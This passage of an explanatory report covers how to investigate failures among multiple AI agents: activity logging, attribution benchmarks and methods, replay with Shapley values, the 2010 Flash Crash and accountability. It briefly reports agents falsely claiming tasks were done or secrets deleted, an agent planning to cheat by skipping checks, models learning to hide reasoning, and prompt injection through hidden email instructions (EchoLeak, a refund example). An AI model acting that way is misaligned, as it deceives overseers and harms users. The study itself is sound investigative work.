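Investigators can turn the table into a graph by drawing an arrow from each change to every later action that depended on it. The arrows show connections that are missing from the separate logs. One runs from the performance agent to the cost agent through version 2 of the list, and another runs from the cost agent to the routing agent through version 3. Arrows also run to the overload from the cost agent through capacity and from the routing agent through load.

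The arrows still show only possible influence. The cost agent lowered the routing agent's limit from 7,600 requests per second to 6,650 when it removed an instance. That arrow didn't change what the routing agent did, because it had only 800 requests per second to send, which would have brought the load to 3,600, below both limits. The removal did harm through the other arrow, by leaving the database with one fewer working instance. The arrow from the performance agent to the cost agent also mattered, because the cost agent would have left the instances alone if it had read version 1. Anyone can check this example with arithmetic, but with real software, engineers may have to run the system again with one action changed.

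To draw such a graph, an investigator needs five pieces of information about every action. The cost agent's record at minute 1 would look like this:

| Field | The cost agent's record |
|---|---|
| What it read | Eight instances on the list; load of 2,800 |
| Version and age | List version 2, written one minute earlier |
| Rule or reason | Listed use of 35% is below 50%, so remove the oldest instance |
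| Action | Remove instance 1 |
| What it changed | List version 2 became version 3; instance 1 stopped serving |

The version and age show whether an agent acted on old information. The cost agent used the latest version, version 2, but its information was incomplete. In Amazon's 2025 outage, by contrast, the slow Enactor relied on an old check. A record of the version it had checked and the version it replaced would have shown at once that it was overwriting a newer plan with an older one.

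The graph also needs a measurement of capacity that does not come from the list. Based on the list alone, the graph would show a load of 3,600 on a capacity of 7,000, which would not explain the failure. Each instance could record when it first answers a request and when it stops, so that the investigator could compare the list with the instances that were working.

Decisions to do nothing can matter too. The performance agent ordered no more instances during the overload. If it logged only its orders, an investigator could not tell whether it had checked the list and seen no problem or had stopped running.

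### What to record about AI agents

A language model needs a longer record than a script. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan (2025), sets out what investigators need in three groups:

- **Activity logs** contain everything that went into and came out of the model, including its instructions, the user's requests, web pages and other outside material, its written reasoning and its actions. They should also cover the surrounding software, such as filters that check the model's output.
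- **System documentation and access** includes the exact version of the model and the other software, their settings, and a history of changes. In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the system itself so that they can reconstruct the incident.
- **Tool information** includes which tools the agent had, what permissions it had, what errors occurred, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it.

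The last item is closest to what the three-agent example requires, but a log of the agent's own inputs and outputs may not include it. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent whose log may consist of pictures of the pages it visited. Those pictures would not show that somebody had agreed to a website's data policy in an earlier session.

EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows why fuller records are needed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information. Outsiders could not tell from what Microsoft and the researchers published whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request, or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. The answer affects the repair, because separating emails more clearly from user requests might prevent the first error but not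 the second.

Reid and colleagues extend this to groups of agents. They recommend execution-chain logging, which records each agent's actions, the messages it passed on, changes of state, its intermediate outputs and the relevant context, so that investigators can reconstruct the whole sequence. The record should also show how an agent interpreted what it received. In their flight-booking example, an entry such as "no departure city given; assumed head office" would show where the wrong airport came from.

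Each running copy of an agent needs its own lasting identifier. If a company runs five copies of the cost agent and the log identifies each only as "cost agent", an investigator cannot tell whether one copy removed five instances or each removed one. Reid and colleagues also advise linking every identifier to a named person responsible for the agent, and not letting agents share an account.

Investigators also need a record of shared files. In the AI Village, belief in the invented contact list spread between agents through an empty file, without any messages between them. Reid and colleagues suggest marking each shared file with who created it and on what evidence. The mark would have shown that an agent had created the file without finding any contacts.

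If the agents belong to different organisations, each organisation may have a complete log of its own agents, but nobody can join the logs. Reid and colleagues propose a shared system of identities and a common log that reveals any later alteration. Each organisation would sign its part with a cryptographic key. They note that a signature proves only that the organisation has vouched for the record, not that the action took place.

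#### The state of the standards

Records are easier to join if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for traces and other records of running software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* cover calls to models, the steps an agent takes, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools.

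These conventions are still changing. The database company Greptime (2026) lists five versions, which added items such as details of tool calls and document searches. One version also renamed the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* advises existing tools not to switch to the newer names by default, so old and new formats can coexist and an investigator may have to translate between them. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they were still marked as in development on 21 August, with no official release.

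Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal for Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many machines), would have agents pass on identifiers for the user and the agent along with the trace. ISO's draft standard *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes what an AI system should be able to log and how to organise the information. Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that the ISO standard reached its final draft in spring 2026, but that neither it nor a related European standard was finished in early June. ISO has since listed its standard as in the last steps before publication.

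Common formats would help most with agents that call each other. The three agents could follow every naming rule and still produce three unconnected traces. To connect the traces, their developers would also have to give the list version numbers and record the version each time an agent reads or changes it.

### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

A language model can explain in plain English what it did, which is convenient for an investigator, but its explanation is not always reliable. In an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, could run commands, and used Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, both now several generations old or close to it. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Some agents said they had deleted confidential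 information that was still accessible. One agent, which had no tool for deleting an email, disabled its own email program to protect a secret without properly checking that the secret was gone.

The reasoning that a model writes before it acts has a similar weakness. Reid and colleagues point out that the written plan may differ from the strategy the model actually follows. They still consider it one of the best tools available, because the model uses it as a scratch pad and cannot solve some tasks without writing certain things down. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's plan to cheat by skipping some checks was evident in its reasoning. But they also cite evidence that penalising a model for such thoughts during training can teach it to hide them. A company that uses the reasoning as evidence therefore has a good reason not to penalise the model for what it writes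 there.

An investigator can test some of these statements against a separate record. Suppose a language model runs the cost agent and writes, "I confirmed that the remaining instances were working before I removed one." If the log of tool calls shows that the model read the list once and never contacted an instance, the statement is false. If the log shows a check of every instance, the statement is at least plausible, but as with "happened before", the log shows only that the check could have influenced the decision.

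The separate record is useful only if the agent cannot change it. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could alter any file in their workspace, including their memories, so a log kept there would have been no more reliable than the agent's own report. Software outside the agent's control should write the log, and the tools should report the result of each action. After a deletion, for example, the tool should check whether the file is still there.

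### What complete records cost

Detailed tracing slows responses and uses storage. When Sigelman and colleagues traced every request in a group of Google search servers, the average response took 16.3% longer. Tracing one request in 16 added 2.1%, which was within the margin of error. Even with sampling, Google's systems produced more than a terabyte of trace data a day in 2010, and engineers wanted to keep it for at least two weeks.

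An AI agent takes fewer steps than a search engine, but each step can involve far more text. The average Dapper span took up 426 bytes. If an agent reads 200,000 characters at each of 50 steps, a full copy of its input would take up about 10 million bytes, the size of about 23,000 spans. Most of the text is the same from one step to the next, so the company could store only the changes, as long as it could rebuild the exact input for any step.

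Privacy problems are harder to solve with better engineering. Dapper recorded the names of the operations programs asked each other to perform but not the data they sent, because engineers investigating a slow service should not be able to read users' private information. For an AI agent, that data may be the most important evidence, because an investigator who knows only that an agent read an email cannot tell whether the email contained hidden instructions.

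Ezell and colleagues suggest a compromise in which public incident reports contain shortened logs without the sensitive parts, while developers keep the complete logs for a limited time and give them to investigators on request. Developers would keep logs longer when an agent handles money or has other access that could make an incident serious. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its rules. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default, which might make it impossible to fully investigate an incident involving those customers.

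Keeping records for only a short time is a particular problem for failures without an obvious fault. People may need weeks to notice that several harmless-looking actions were connected, and by then the records of the earliest actions may be gone.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Stock exchanges keep some of the most detailed records of any industry, yet researchers still disagree about the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, one of the best-known failures in finance. That afternoon, US share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. US shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value, according to Reid and colleagues.

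Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* in September 2010. The report focused on the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 pm on May 6, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was designed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

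High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and soon began reselling them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, and the selling program responded to higher volume by selling faster. Its target for each minute was 9% of the previous minute's volume, which meant 900 contracts if 10,000 had traded and 9,000 if 100,000 had. The program treated volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, much as the cost agent treated every instance on the list as working. The fall in the E-mini stopped after the exchange automatically paused trading in it for five seconds.

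Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, examined records of individual E-mini trades on the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. An earlier version of the paper concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by how they responded to the selling. If so, their usual trading did harm in unusual conditions, and an investigator looking for a trader who had acted differently that day would have missed it.

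Traders normally keep the prices of the E-mini and similar investments in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. This also spreads a large sale across several markets. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) find that this trading broke down during the crash, which could have left the E-mini market to absorb the selling without buyers from elsewhere. They describe their evidence as suggestive.

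These accounts can all be partly true. The large sale, the rapid reselling and the broken link between markets could each have been necessary for a fall of that size. The accounts differ mainly in which condition they emphasize, and that affects the remedy. A regulator might restrict selling programs that ignore price, pause trading sooner, or try to strengthen the links between markets.

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. On the day of the crash, his program had placed large E-mini sell orders that, according to the authorities, at times made up at least a fifth of all sell orders waiting in that market. He switched the program off shortly before the steepest fall. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but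 the plea did not establish that he had caused the crash.

The regulators' 2010 report did not mention him, although the exchange had records of his orders. A study of completed trades would also miss orders that he cancelled before anyone could accept them. He was missed partly because of which records people examined. Keeping the data for years made the later case possible.

Even a complete set of orders and trades contains only half of a read-and-write graph. It shows the writes, which are what each trader did to the market. It does not show which prices and orders a trader's program had read, or what the program would have done without Sarao's orders. The traders' companies might have had some of that information, in hundreds of separate systems. From the exchange's records alone, an investigator can establish when Sarao placed and cancelled his orders, but not how many other traders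 sold because of them.

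## Can replaying a failure show which actions mattered?

A graph of reads and writes shows only which actions could have affected others, so an investigator may have to change one action and run the system again to see whether it mattered. A team of AI agents may take dozens of steps to answer one question, and a rerun can turn out differently even if nobody changes anything. Most researchers have therefore asked language models to read the log of a failed run and judge which step was to blame, and only a few have rerun the agents.

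### The search for the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set the task that most later work follows, which is to name the responsible agent and the decisive step from the log of a failed run. They assume that agents take turns, so that each step belongs to one agent. Their definition works like this:

1. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds.
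2. Take a failed run in which agent *i* makes a mistake at step *t*. Replace that action with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, and let the later steps adjust.
3. Set Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if Z changes from 1 to 0, and Δ(*i*, *t*) = 0 if it does not. A mistake with Δ = 1 is decisive.
4. If several mistakes are decisive, the answer is the one with the smallest *t*, the earliest.

The researchers also published a benchmark, Who&When, with 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. Of these logs, 126 come from teams that a program assembled for one question each, and none has more than ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

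Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion. Each label is an informed opinion about what a correction would have done, because the experts judged from the logs and did not rerun the agents to check.

The early results were poor. When GPT-4o read a whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time. It was better at finding the right step when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but it succeeded only 14.2% of the time. That figure is an unweighted average of four results, for short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the team's question. Weighted by the number of logs, it would be about 16%. Random guessing scored 19.1% on the short logs and 4.2% on the long ones. On the short logs without the correct answer, GPT-4o scored 15.3%, which is worse than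 chance. On the longest logs, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

The same methods were more useful across many failures. Each method correctly identified the agent in the hand-built team that caused the most failures, which is enough for an engineer deciding which agent to improve first.

### Better scores in 2026

The best methods of 2026 organise the log before identifying the cause of a failure. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called CHIEF, which divides the run into subtasks and links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used. A language model writes an acceptance test for each subtask, and CHIEF works backwards from the end to find subtasks that failed their tests. It then rules out steps that only passed on an earlier error and errors that the team of agents later corrected. When agents are stuck in a loop, CHIEF attributes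 the failure to the planner if it kept giving the same instruction, or to the agent carrying out the instructions if the planner tried new approaches and the work still failed.

The graph does not help much by itself. On the long logs, adding it raised accuracy on steps from 5% to 19% but lowered accuracy on agents from 50% to 38%. The complete method reached 29% on steps and 78% on agents.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which starts from the step where the failure became visible. It traces the information behind that step back to its sources, then follows it forward, noting where an error appears, spreads, changes or gets corrected. It searches for loops separately. At most four candidates remain, and a language model judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

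Other researchers have trained small models to identify where a failure began. AgenTracer created training examples with known starting points by replaying failed runs with corrections and by inserting errors into runs. GraphTracer adds information about which agents used which other agents' results.

The table gives step-level accuracy when the method is not given the correct answer to the team's question. The GPT-4o figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest come from Liao and colleagues, who took some from earlier papers.

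| Method | Short logs (126) | Long logs (58) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| GraphTracer | 44.4% | 28.0% |
| CHIEF | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| EMFA | 50.0% | 32.8% |

The improvement since 2025 is large, but the ranking of the best methods is less certain. EMFA leads CHIEF by 19 logs to 17 on the long logs, and the two methods used different language models. EMFA's scores come from GPT-4o. With three other models, it found about 40% of the steps in the short logs and 25% to 29% in the long ones, no better than CHIEF.

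Some published scores do not belong in the table. CHIEF reaches 52.0% on the short logs when given the correct answer, so a paper that supplies the answer can wrongly appear to be ahead. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, trained their method on half of the benchmark and tested it on 40%. In their tests, AgenTracer found at most 11.9% of the steps in the short logs, compared with the 37.3% above. They also found that several methods tend to attribute failures to agents that check or fetch information late in a run, because earlier mistakes first become visible there.

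In the last stage of CHIEF and EMFA, which both describe as counterfactual, a language model imagines the corrected run instead of rerunning the task. FAMAS, one of the methods that Wang, Wu and colleagues compared, reruns the task many times and looks for statistical differences between the runs. It found 41.4% of the steps in the long logs, more than any other method in the table, but only 23.8% in the short ones, and it needed the correct answer. It also used about 432,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) for each long log, compared with CHIEF's 55,000.

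### When no single correction is enough

Suppose a team of agents has to report a company's revenue and its number of employees, and different agents get the two figures wrong. Correcting either figure alone still leaves the report wrong, so neither mistake is decisive under the definition, which works only when correcting a single step would prevent the failure.

Zhang and colleagues' wording partly hides this problem, because they write that the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, that would also repair the second wrong figure, so the first mistake in almost any run would be decisive. Liao and colleagues let the rest of the run continue from the correction, which could leave the second mistake in place. Both papers measure success against the same labels.

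Choosing the earliest decisive step is a convention. It makes sense when the later mistakes follow from the first, but an investigator could equally choose the last step at which a change would still have prevented the failure, or the step whose correction helps most. In the three-agent example, if "correcting" an action means withholding it, the earliest decisive action is the performance agent's order, the latest is the routing agent's extra traffic, and correcting any one of the three agents' actions would help equally.

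In their survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) find that most methods still assume a single cause. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked whether CHIEF works when a failure builds up from several small deviations.

#### DCFA

When errors are joint, so that no single correction fully repairs the run, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. To measure this, a language model writes a corrected version of the run. DCFA then corrects only step 1 of the original run, then steps 1 and 2, and so on, leaving the later steps unchanged. For each version, a model predicts the final answer, and a program measures how close that answer is in meaning to the correct one. A step's score is how much closer the answer gets when its correction is added to the earlier ones.

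In one of the paper's cases, a team had to find the character missing from a program in the language Unlambda. It answered "k", but the correct answer was a backtick. The web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the coordinator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and the assistant made up a solution based on them at step 12. According to the paper, correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped but not enough, and correcting step 12 helped most, so DCFA names step 12. An engineer who sees only that result will not learn that the search also needs repair.

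The scores also depend on the sequence of the corrections. Suppose DCFA scored the three-agent example, again correcting each action by withholding it. If it first withheld only the performance agent's order, the load of 3,600 requests per second would still exceed the capacity of 3,000, so the performance agent would score nothing. Withholding the cost agent's removal as well would prevent the overload, so the cost agent would get all the credit. If DCFA worked backwards from the last action instead, the routing agent would get all the credit.

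DCFA's best results on Who&When are 53.2% on the short logs and 24.1% on the long ones, each with a different language model. DCFA uses the correct answer, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table.

#### Benchmarks with more than one answer

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark that accepts several answers. Three experts independently examined every step of 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as contributing to the failure, all three marked 16%, two marked 28%, and only one marked the remaining 56%. Some disagreements arose because the experts had different ideas of a good plan. For instance, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

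The benchmark ranks steps by how many experts marked them and scores a model on how closely its ranking matches. Most models did far better than chance, so In and colleagues argued that the poor early results came from badly designed benchmarks rather than weak models. Their evidence does not separate the two explanations, because they used both newer models than GPT-4o and a more forgiving score. They also asked the experts to mark every step that contributed to the failure, rather than one decisive step, which gives people more to disagree about.

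*POIROT* (2026) reports tests in two environments where the correct answer can include several components, and the method gets credit only if it names exactly that set. These tests allow for joint faults but not for disagreement among experts about which components were at fault.

### Running the failure again

Causal Agent Replay (Shah, 2026) is a program that reruns an agent instead of asking a model to judge the log. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund does the damage, but the agent decided on it one step earlier.

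To test a step, the program does the following:

1. It restores everything the agent had in front of it at that step, including its instructions, its tools and the earlier messages.
2. It lets the same model choose again, with nothing else changed. Shah calls this resampling.
3. It lets the run continue to the end, so the model also chooses every later action afresh.
4. It repeats this many times and compares the share of runs that fail with the original outcome.

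The program can also force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the earlier messages or swap in another model.

A variation on the three-agent example shows a complication with resampling. Suppose a language model runs the cost agent, while the performance and routing agents are still scripts. When the list shows eight instances, the model removes the oldest in 60% of runs and waits in the other 40%. The original run failed.

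| Step resampled | Runs that fail | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Performance agent's order | 60% | −40 points |
| Cost agent's removal | 60% | −40 points |
| Routing agent's extra traffic | 100% | None |

The performance agent makes the same choice every time, but it appears to matter as much as the cost agent because resampling its step also gives the cost agent another chance to wait. Shah deals with this by choosing the point of commitment, the latest step at which resampling still makes a clear difference. Here, that is the cost agent's removal.

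The point of commitment is the last real choice in the run, and it may not be a mistake. If the routing agent were the language model and the cost agent a script, the routing agent would be the point of commitment. In the original example all three agents are scripts, so every rerun would fail and resampling would find nothing, even though each action passes the but-for test. To show that the actions mattered, an investigator would have to force a different action or change what an agent read.

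#### Splitting credit between steps

For failures that need several steps, the program calculates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among those who produced it. The program starts with all steps free to vary, then fixes them one at a time to what the agent originally did. Each step gets credit for how much the risk of failure rises when it is fixed. That increase depends on which steps were fixed earlier, so a step's Shapley value is the average increase over all possible orders.

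Shah tested this on an artificial three-step run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The paper gives the total to be divided as 1 − *q*² = 0.91, where *q* is the chance that one of these steps goes wrong when the program resamples it, so *q* is 0.3. The run always fails when both steps are fixed at their original bad actions and fails in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases when neither is fixed, a difference of 0.91. The two steps play the same part, so each should get 0.455 and the third step nothing.

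The program estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, which summed to 0.909 before rounding. Resampling one step at a time would have given 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.70 for the later one. These sum to 1.61, far more than the total to be divided.

This is a useful check because the right answer is known, but the run is tiny and artificial. The paper reports no accuracy on Who&When or any other set of real failures.

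#### What a rerun cannot settle

The demonstrations use mocked tools, which imitate the real ones without having any real effects. Mocking is sensible because replaying the customer-service agent a hundred times with its real tools might issue a hundred refunds. But if the agent tries something new in a rerun, someone has to decide how the outside world would have responded. For the database agents, engineers would need to simulate the whole tier, and a simulation that treated new instances as immediately ready would never reproduce the failure.

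Random variation makes small effects hard to see. If 12 of 20 reruns fail, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 39% to 78%. If 60 of 100 fail, it runs from about 50% to 69%. Shah notes that a hosted model may answer the same input differently even at its least random setting, but that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed can repeat a run exactly.

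More reruns narrow the interval but take more computation. For a run of 50 steps, 100 reruns from each step would take as much computation as about 2,550 complete runs. Exact Shapley values would require testing about 10¹⁵ combinations of fixed and free steps, so the program samples orders of the steps at random until it reaches its computation limit.

Xia and colleagues add that conclusions from replay can be unstable, because changing one step also changes later instructions, tool results and how the agents coordinate. Some of that change is part of the effect an investigator wants to measure, but it is hard to separate from what would have varied anyway. Shah leaves isolating a step's direct effect to future work.

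### Shapley values for the three agents

The three-agent example has no random variation, so its Shapley values can be calculated exactly. An investigator still has to choose what it means for an agent to be absent.

One option is to switch whole agents on or off. An agent that is off does nothing, and the others respond to the resulting situation. The database is overloaded only if all three agents are on.

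The other option is to force or withhold the recorded actions. If the investigator withholds the performance agent's order, the cost agent still removes an instance and the routing agent still sends its 800 requests per second. The three serving instances then receive 3,600 requests per second in total, so the removal and the traffic are enough to overload the database without the order.

With three agents there are six orders in which to add them. The table shows whose arrival causes the overload in each.

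| Order of arrival | Agents switched on or off | Actions forced or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, cost, routing | Routing | Routing |
| Performance, routing, cost | Cost | Cost |
| Cost, performance, routing | Routing | Routing |
| Cost, routing, performance | Performance | Routing |
| Routing, performance, cost | Cost | Cost |
| Routing, cost, performance | Performance | Cost |
| **Shapley values (performance, cost, routing)** | **1/3, 1/3, 1/3** | **0, 1/2, 1/2** |

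The performance agent's share falls from a third to zero because its order did harm only through the other two agents. Once the investigator forces those agents' actions, the order no longer does any harm.

Both calculations are correct. Switching agents on and off shows what would happen if a company ran the system without one of them. Forcing actions shows which ones directly produced the overload, but it makes agents do things they would never have done. Without the order, the cost agent would have to remove an instance at 70% use, against its own rule, and the routing agent would have to send 800 requests per second when its limit left room for only 50.

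The result also depends on how the investigator measures harm. Suppose the investigator forces or withholds actions and counts the requests lost in the first ten minutes. Without the performance agent's order, no new instances would arrive at minute 5, and the shortfall of 600 requests per second would last from minute 2 to minute 10. That would lose 288,000 requests, compared with 108,000 with the order. The Shapley values are 84,000 each for the cost and routing agents and −60,000 for the performance agent, because its order ended the overload. These values add up to the actual loss, but the performance agent's single negative score doesn't show that the same order also set off the failure.

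Shapley values can also divide the loss in the version with two routing agents, each sending 300 requests per second. Switching agents on or off gives shares of 21,000 lost requests each for the performance and cost agents and 15,000 for each routing agent. Unlike degrees of responsibility, these shares add up to the total loss of 72,000 requests.

### Testing the connections

Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, object that Shapley scores show how much each agent contributed but not how trouble spread between them. They studied agents that had learned by trial and error to cooperate in simulated games. Their method graphs this spread, with arrows showing how strongly one agent influenced another, how often that influence was growing, and how long the trouble took to reach the second agent.

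The method found the agent where the trouble began in 88% to 99% of cases, even though a more sensitive agent may show signs of trouble first. But the researchers assume that each failure starts with a single agent. The method also requires mathematical access to what the agents have learned, which an investigator with only logs doesn't have.

A simpler test for the three-agent example is to cut one connection at a time and recalculate. This changes what one component receives from another, while every agent still follows its own rule. In Causal Agent Replay, changing what a tool returned does much the same for a single agent.

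| Connection cut | What happens |
|---|---|
| The order no longer affects the cost agent's figures | It finds 70% use and removes nothing, so there is no overload |
| The order no longer affects the routing agent's limit | It sends only 50 requests per second, so there is no overload |
| The removal no longer takes an instance out of service | Four instances carry 3,600, so there is no overload |
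| The removal no longer affects the routing agent's limit | It still sends 800, so the overload is unchanged |
| The order no longer brings new instances into service | The overload continues after minute 5 |

The table shows why the performance agent's score can be a third, zero or negative. The agent's order misled two other agents through the list, but later ended the overload by adding capacity. Switching the agent off would remove both effects, while changing how the cost agent reads the list would prevent this overload and keep the new capacity.

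## Who is accountable when no component broke its rules?

Customers whose requests went unserved in the three-agent failure will want somebody to answer for it. Replaying the failure shows what each action did to the database, but not who is accountable. Suppose a delivery driver brakes hard to avoid a child, and a vase breaks in the back of the van. The driver caused the damage but is not to blame. The courier company may still owe the customer the price of the vase, because it promised intact delivery. The manager who decides how staff load the vans ought to explain what happened and find a safer way to load them.

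Accountability here means the duty to explain a failure and see to its repair. A person can have that duty without having done anything wrong. Different parties can cause the harm, deserve blame, owe compensation and be accountable. All three agents in the example caused the overload, but a script cannot deserve blame, pay a customer or answer for the failure, so blame, compensation and accountability fall on people and organisations.

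### Many hands and the nearest human

When many people contribute to a bad outcome, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) credits the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) with naming this the problem of many hands. Thompson, who was writing about government officials, argued for judging each official's own contribution. He rejected both the idea that whoever is at the top is responsible for everything and the idea that only the group as a whole is responsible.

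Helen Nissenbaum examined the problem in software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards, weak testing and a manufacturer that was slow to believe the hospitals all contributed. Nissenbaum describes three other barriers to accountability in computing: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame "the computer", and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

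In other cases, one person takes nearly all the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's account, the person nearest to an automated system protects the system by absorbing the blame, even if that person had little control over it. After an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

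A company could easily create a crumple zone in the three-agent example by requiring an engineer to approve every removal. At minute 1 the engineer would see eight instances at 35% use and approve the removal. The company could then truthfully report that a human had authorised the removal of a working instance.

Reid and colleagues describe how this kind of oversight weakens. Reviewers come to trust automated output, and a stream of approval requests wears them down until they approve by reflex. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's workload, giving reviewers the authority to stop agents and reverse their actions, and putting known errors in the queue to see whether anyone catches them. These measures are sensible, but they would not have helped an engineer whose screen showed the wrong capacity.

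### How much blame belongs to a group?

Friedenberg and Halpern offer a way to calculate blame when people could have prevented a harm by working together. They start from a definition for one person, by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), which depends on how much that person could have expected to reduce the risk and what it would have cost them:

blame = *d* × (*N* − *c*) / *N*

Here *d* is how much lower the probability of the harm would have been if the person had acted differently, and *c* is the extra cost of doing so. *N* is larger than any cost under consideration, and a smaller *N* makes cost a better excuse. If the person had several alternatives, the measure uses the one that gives the highest result. Unlike the degree of responsibility, this measure accounts for what people believed and what they would have had to give up.

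The formula gives an odd result for groups. In one of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, 100 fishermen live by a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman expects ten others to overfish, so he sees no point in holding back, and all the fish die. For each fisherman, *d* is close to zero, and so is the blame. No one can call his belief unreasonable, since it turned out to be correct.

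Friedenberg and Halpern therefore apply the formula to the group, with *c* as the effort needed to coordinate. The group is quite blameworthy if the fishermen could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing, but hardly blameworthy if no two of them share a language.

One way to divide a group's blame among its members is to set three conditions. The shares must add up to the total, and renaming people must not change their shares. If someone adds at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one situation as in another, their share in the first must be at least as large as in the second. Only the Shapley value meets all three conditions.

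In another example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone wants, but five members vote no for their own reasons. One of them, who could have switched at a cost of 2,000, gets a blame score of 0.073. Another, with the same beliefs but a cost of 500, gets 0.120. A member who voted yes still gets 0.022 because she could have pressured the others. Each score depends on that member's own beliefs and costs, so the scores do not add up to a single total.

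We can try the same method on the teams behind the three agents, using invented numbers. Suppose the teams should have expected a 20% chance of an overload like this within a year, and that any of the repairs below would have cut it to 2%, so *d* is 0.18. Let *N* be 100.

| Teams that act | Cheapest repair | Cost | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance team alone | None | None | 0 |
| Cost team, routing team, or both | Test every instance directly | 40 | 0.18 × 0.60 = 0.108 |
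| Performance team with at least one other | Mark new instances as "starting" and read the mark | 10 | 0.18 × 0.90 = 0.162 |

The group's total blame is 0.162. The Shapley value divides this into 0.063 each for the cost and routing teams and 0.036 for the performance team. Although its agent's order was sensible, the performance team gets a share because its help would have made the repair much cheaper.

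These decimals should not be taken too seriously, because few companies write down such probabilities and costs before a failure, and people who estimate them afterwards know how things turned out. Friedenberg and Halpern also leave open whether to use the beliefs that the people involved actually had or those that society thinks they should have had. They mention a deeper objection from the philosopher David Cooper (1968), who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a fixed amount in each. On that view, some blame belongs to the group but to none of its members.

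Whatever the exact numbers and however the blame is divided, "every agent followed its rule" is a poor defence for the company if the managers of the three teams could have found the problem with an afternoon of joint testing, and a much better one if finding it would have taken months of work.

### Why safety investigators leave blame out

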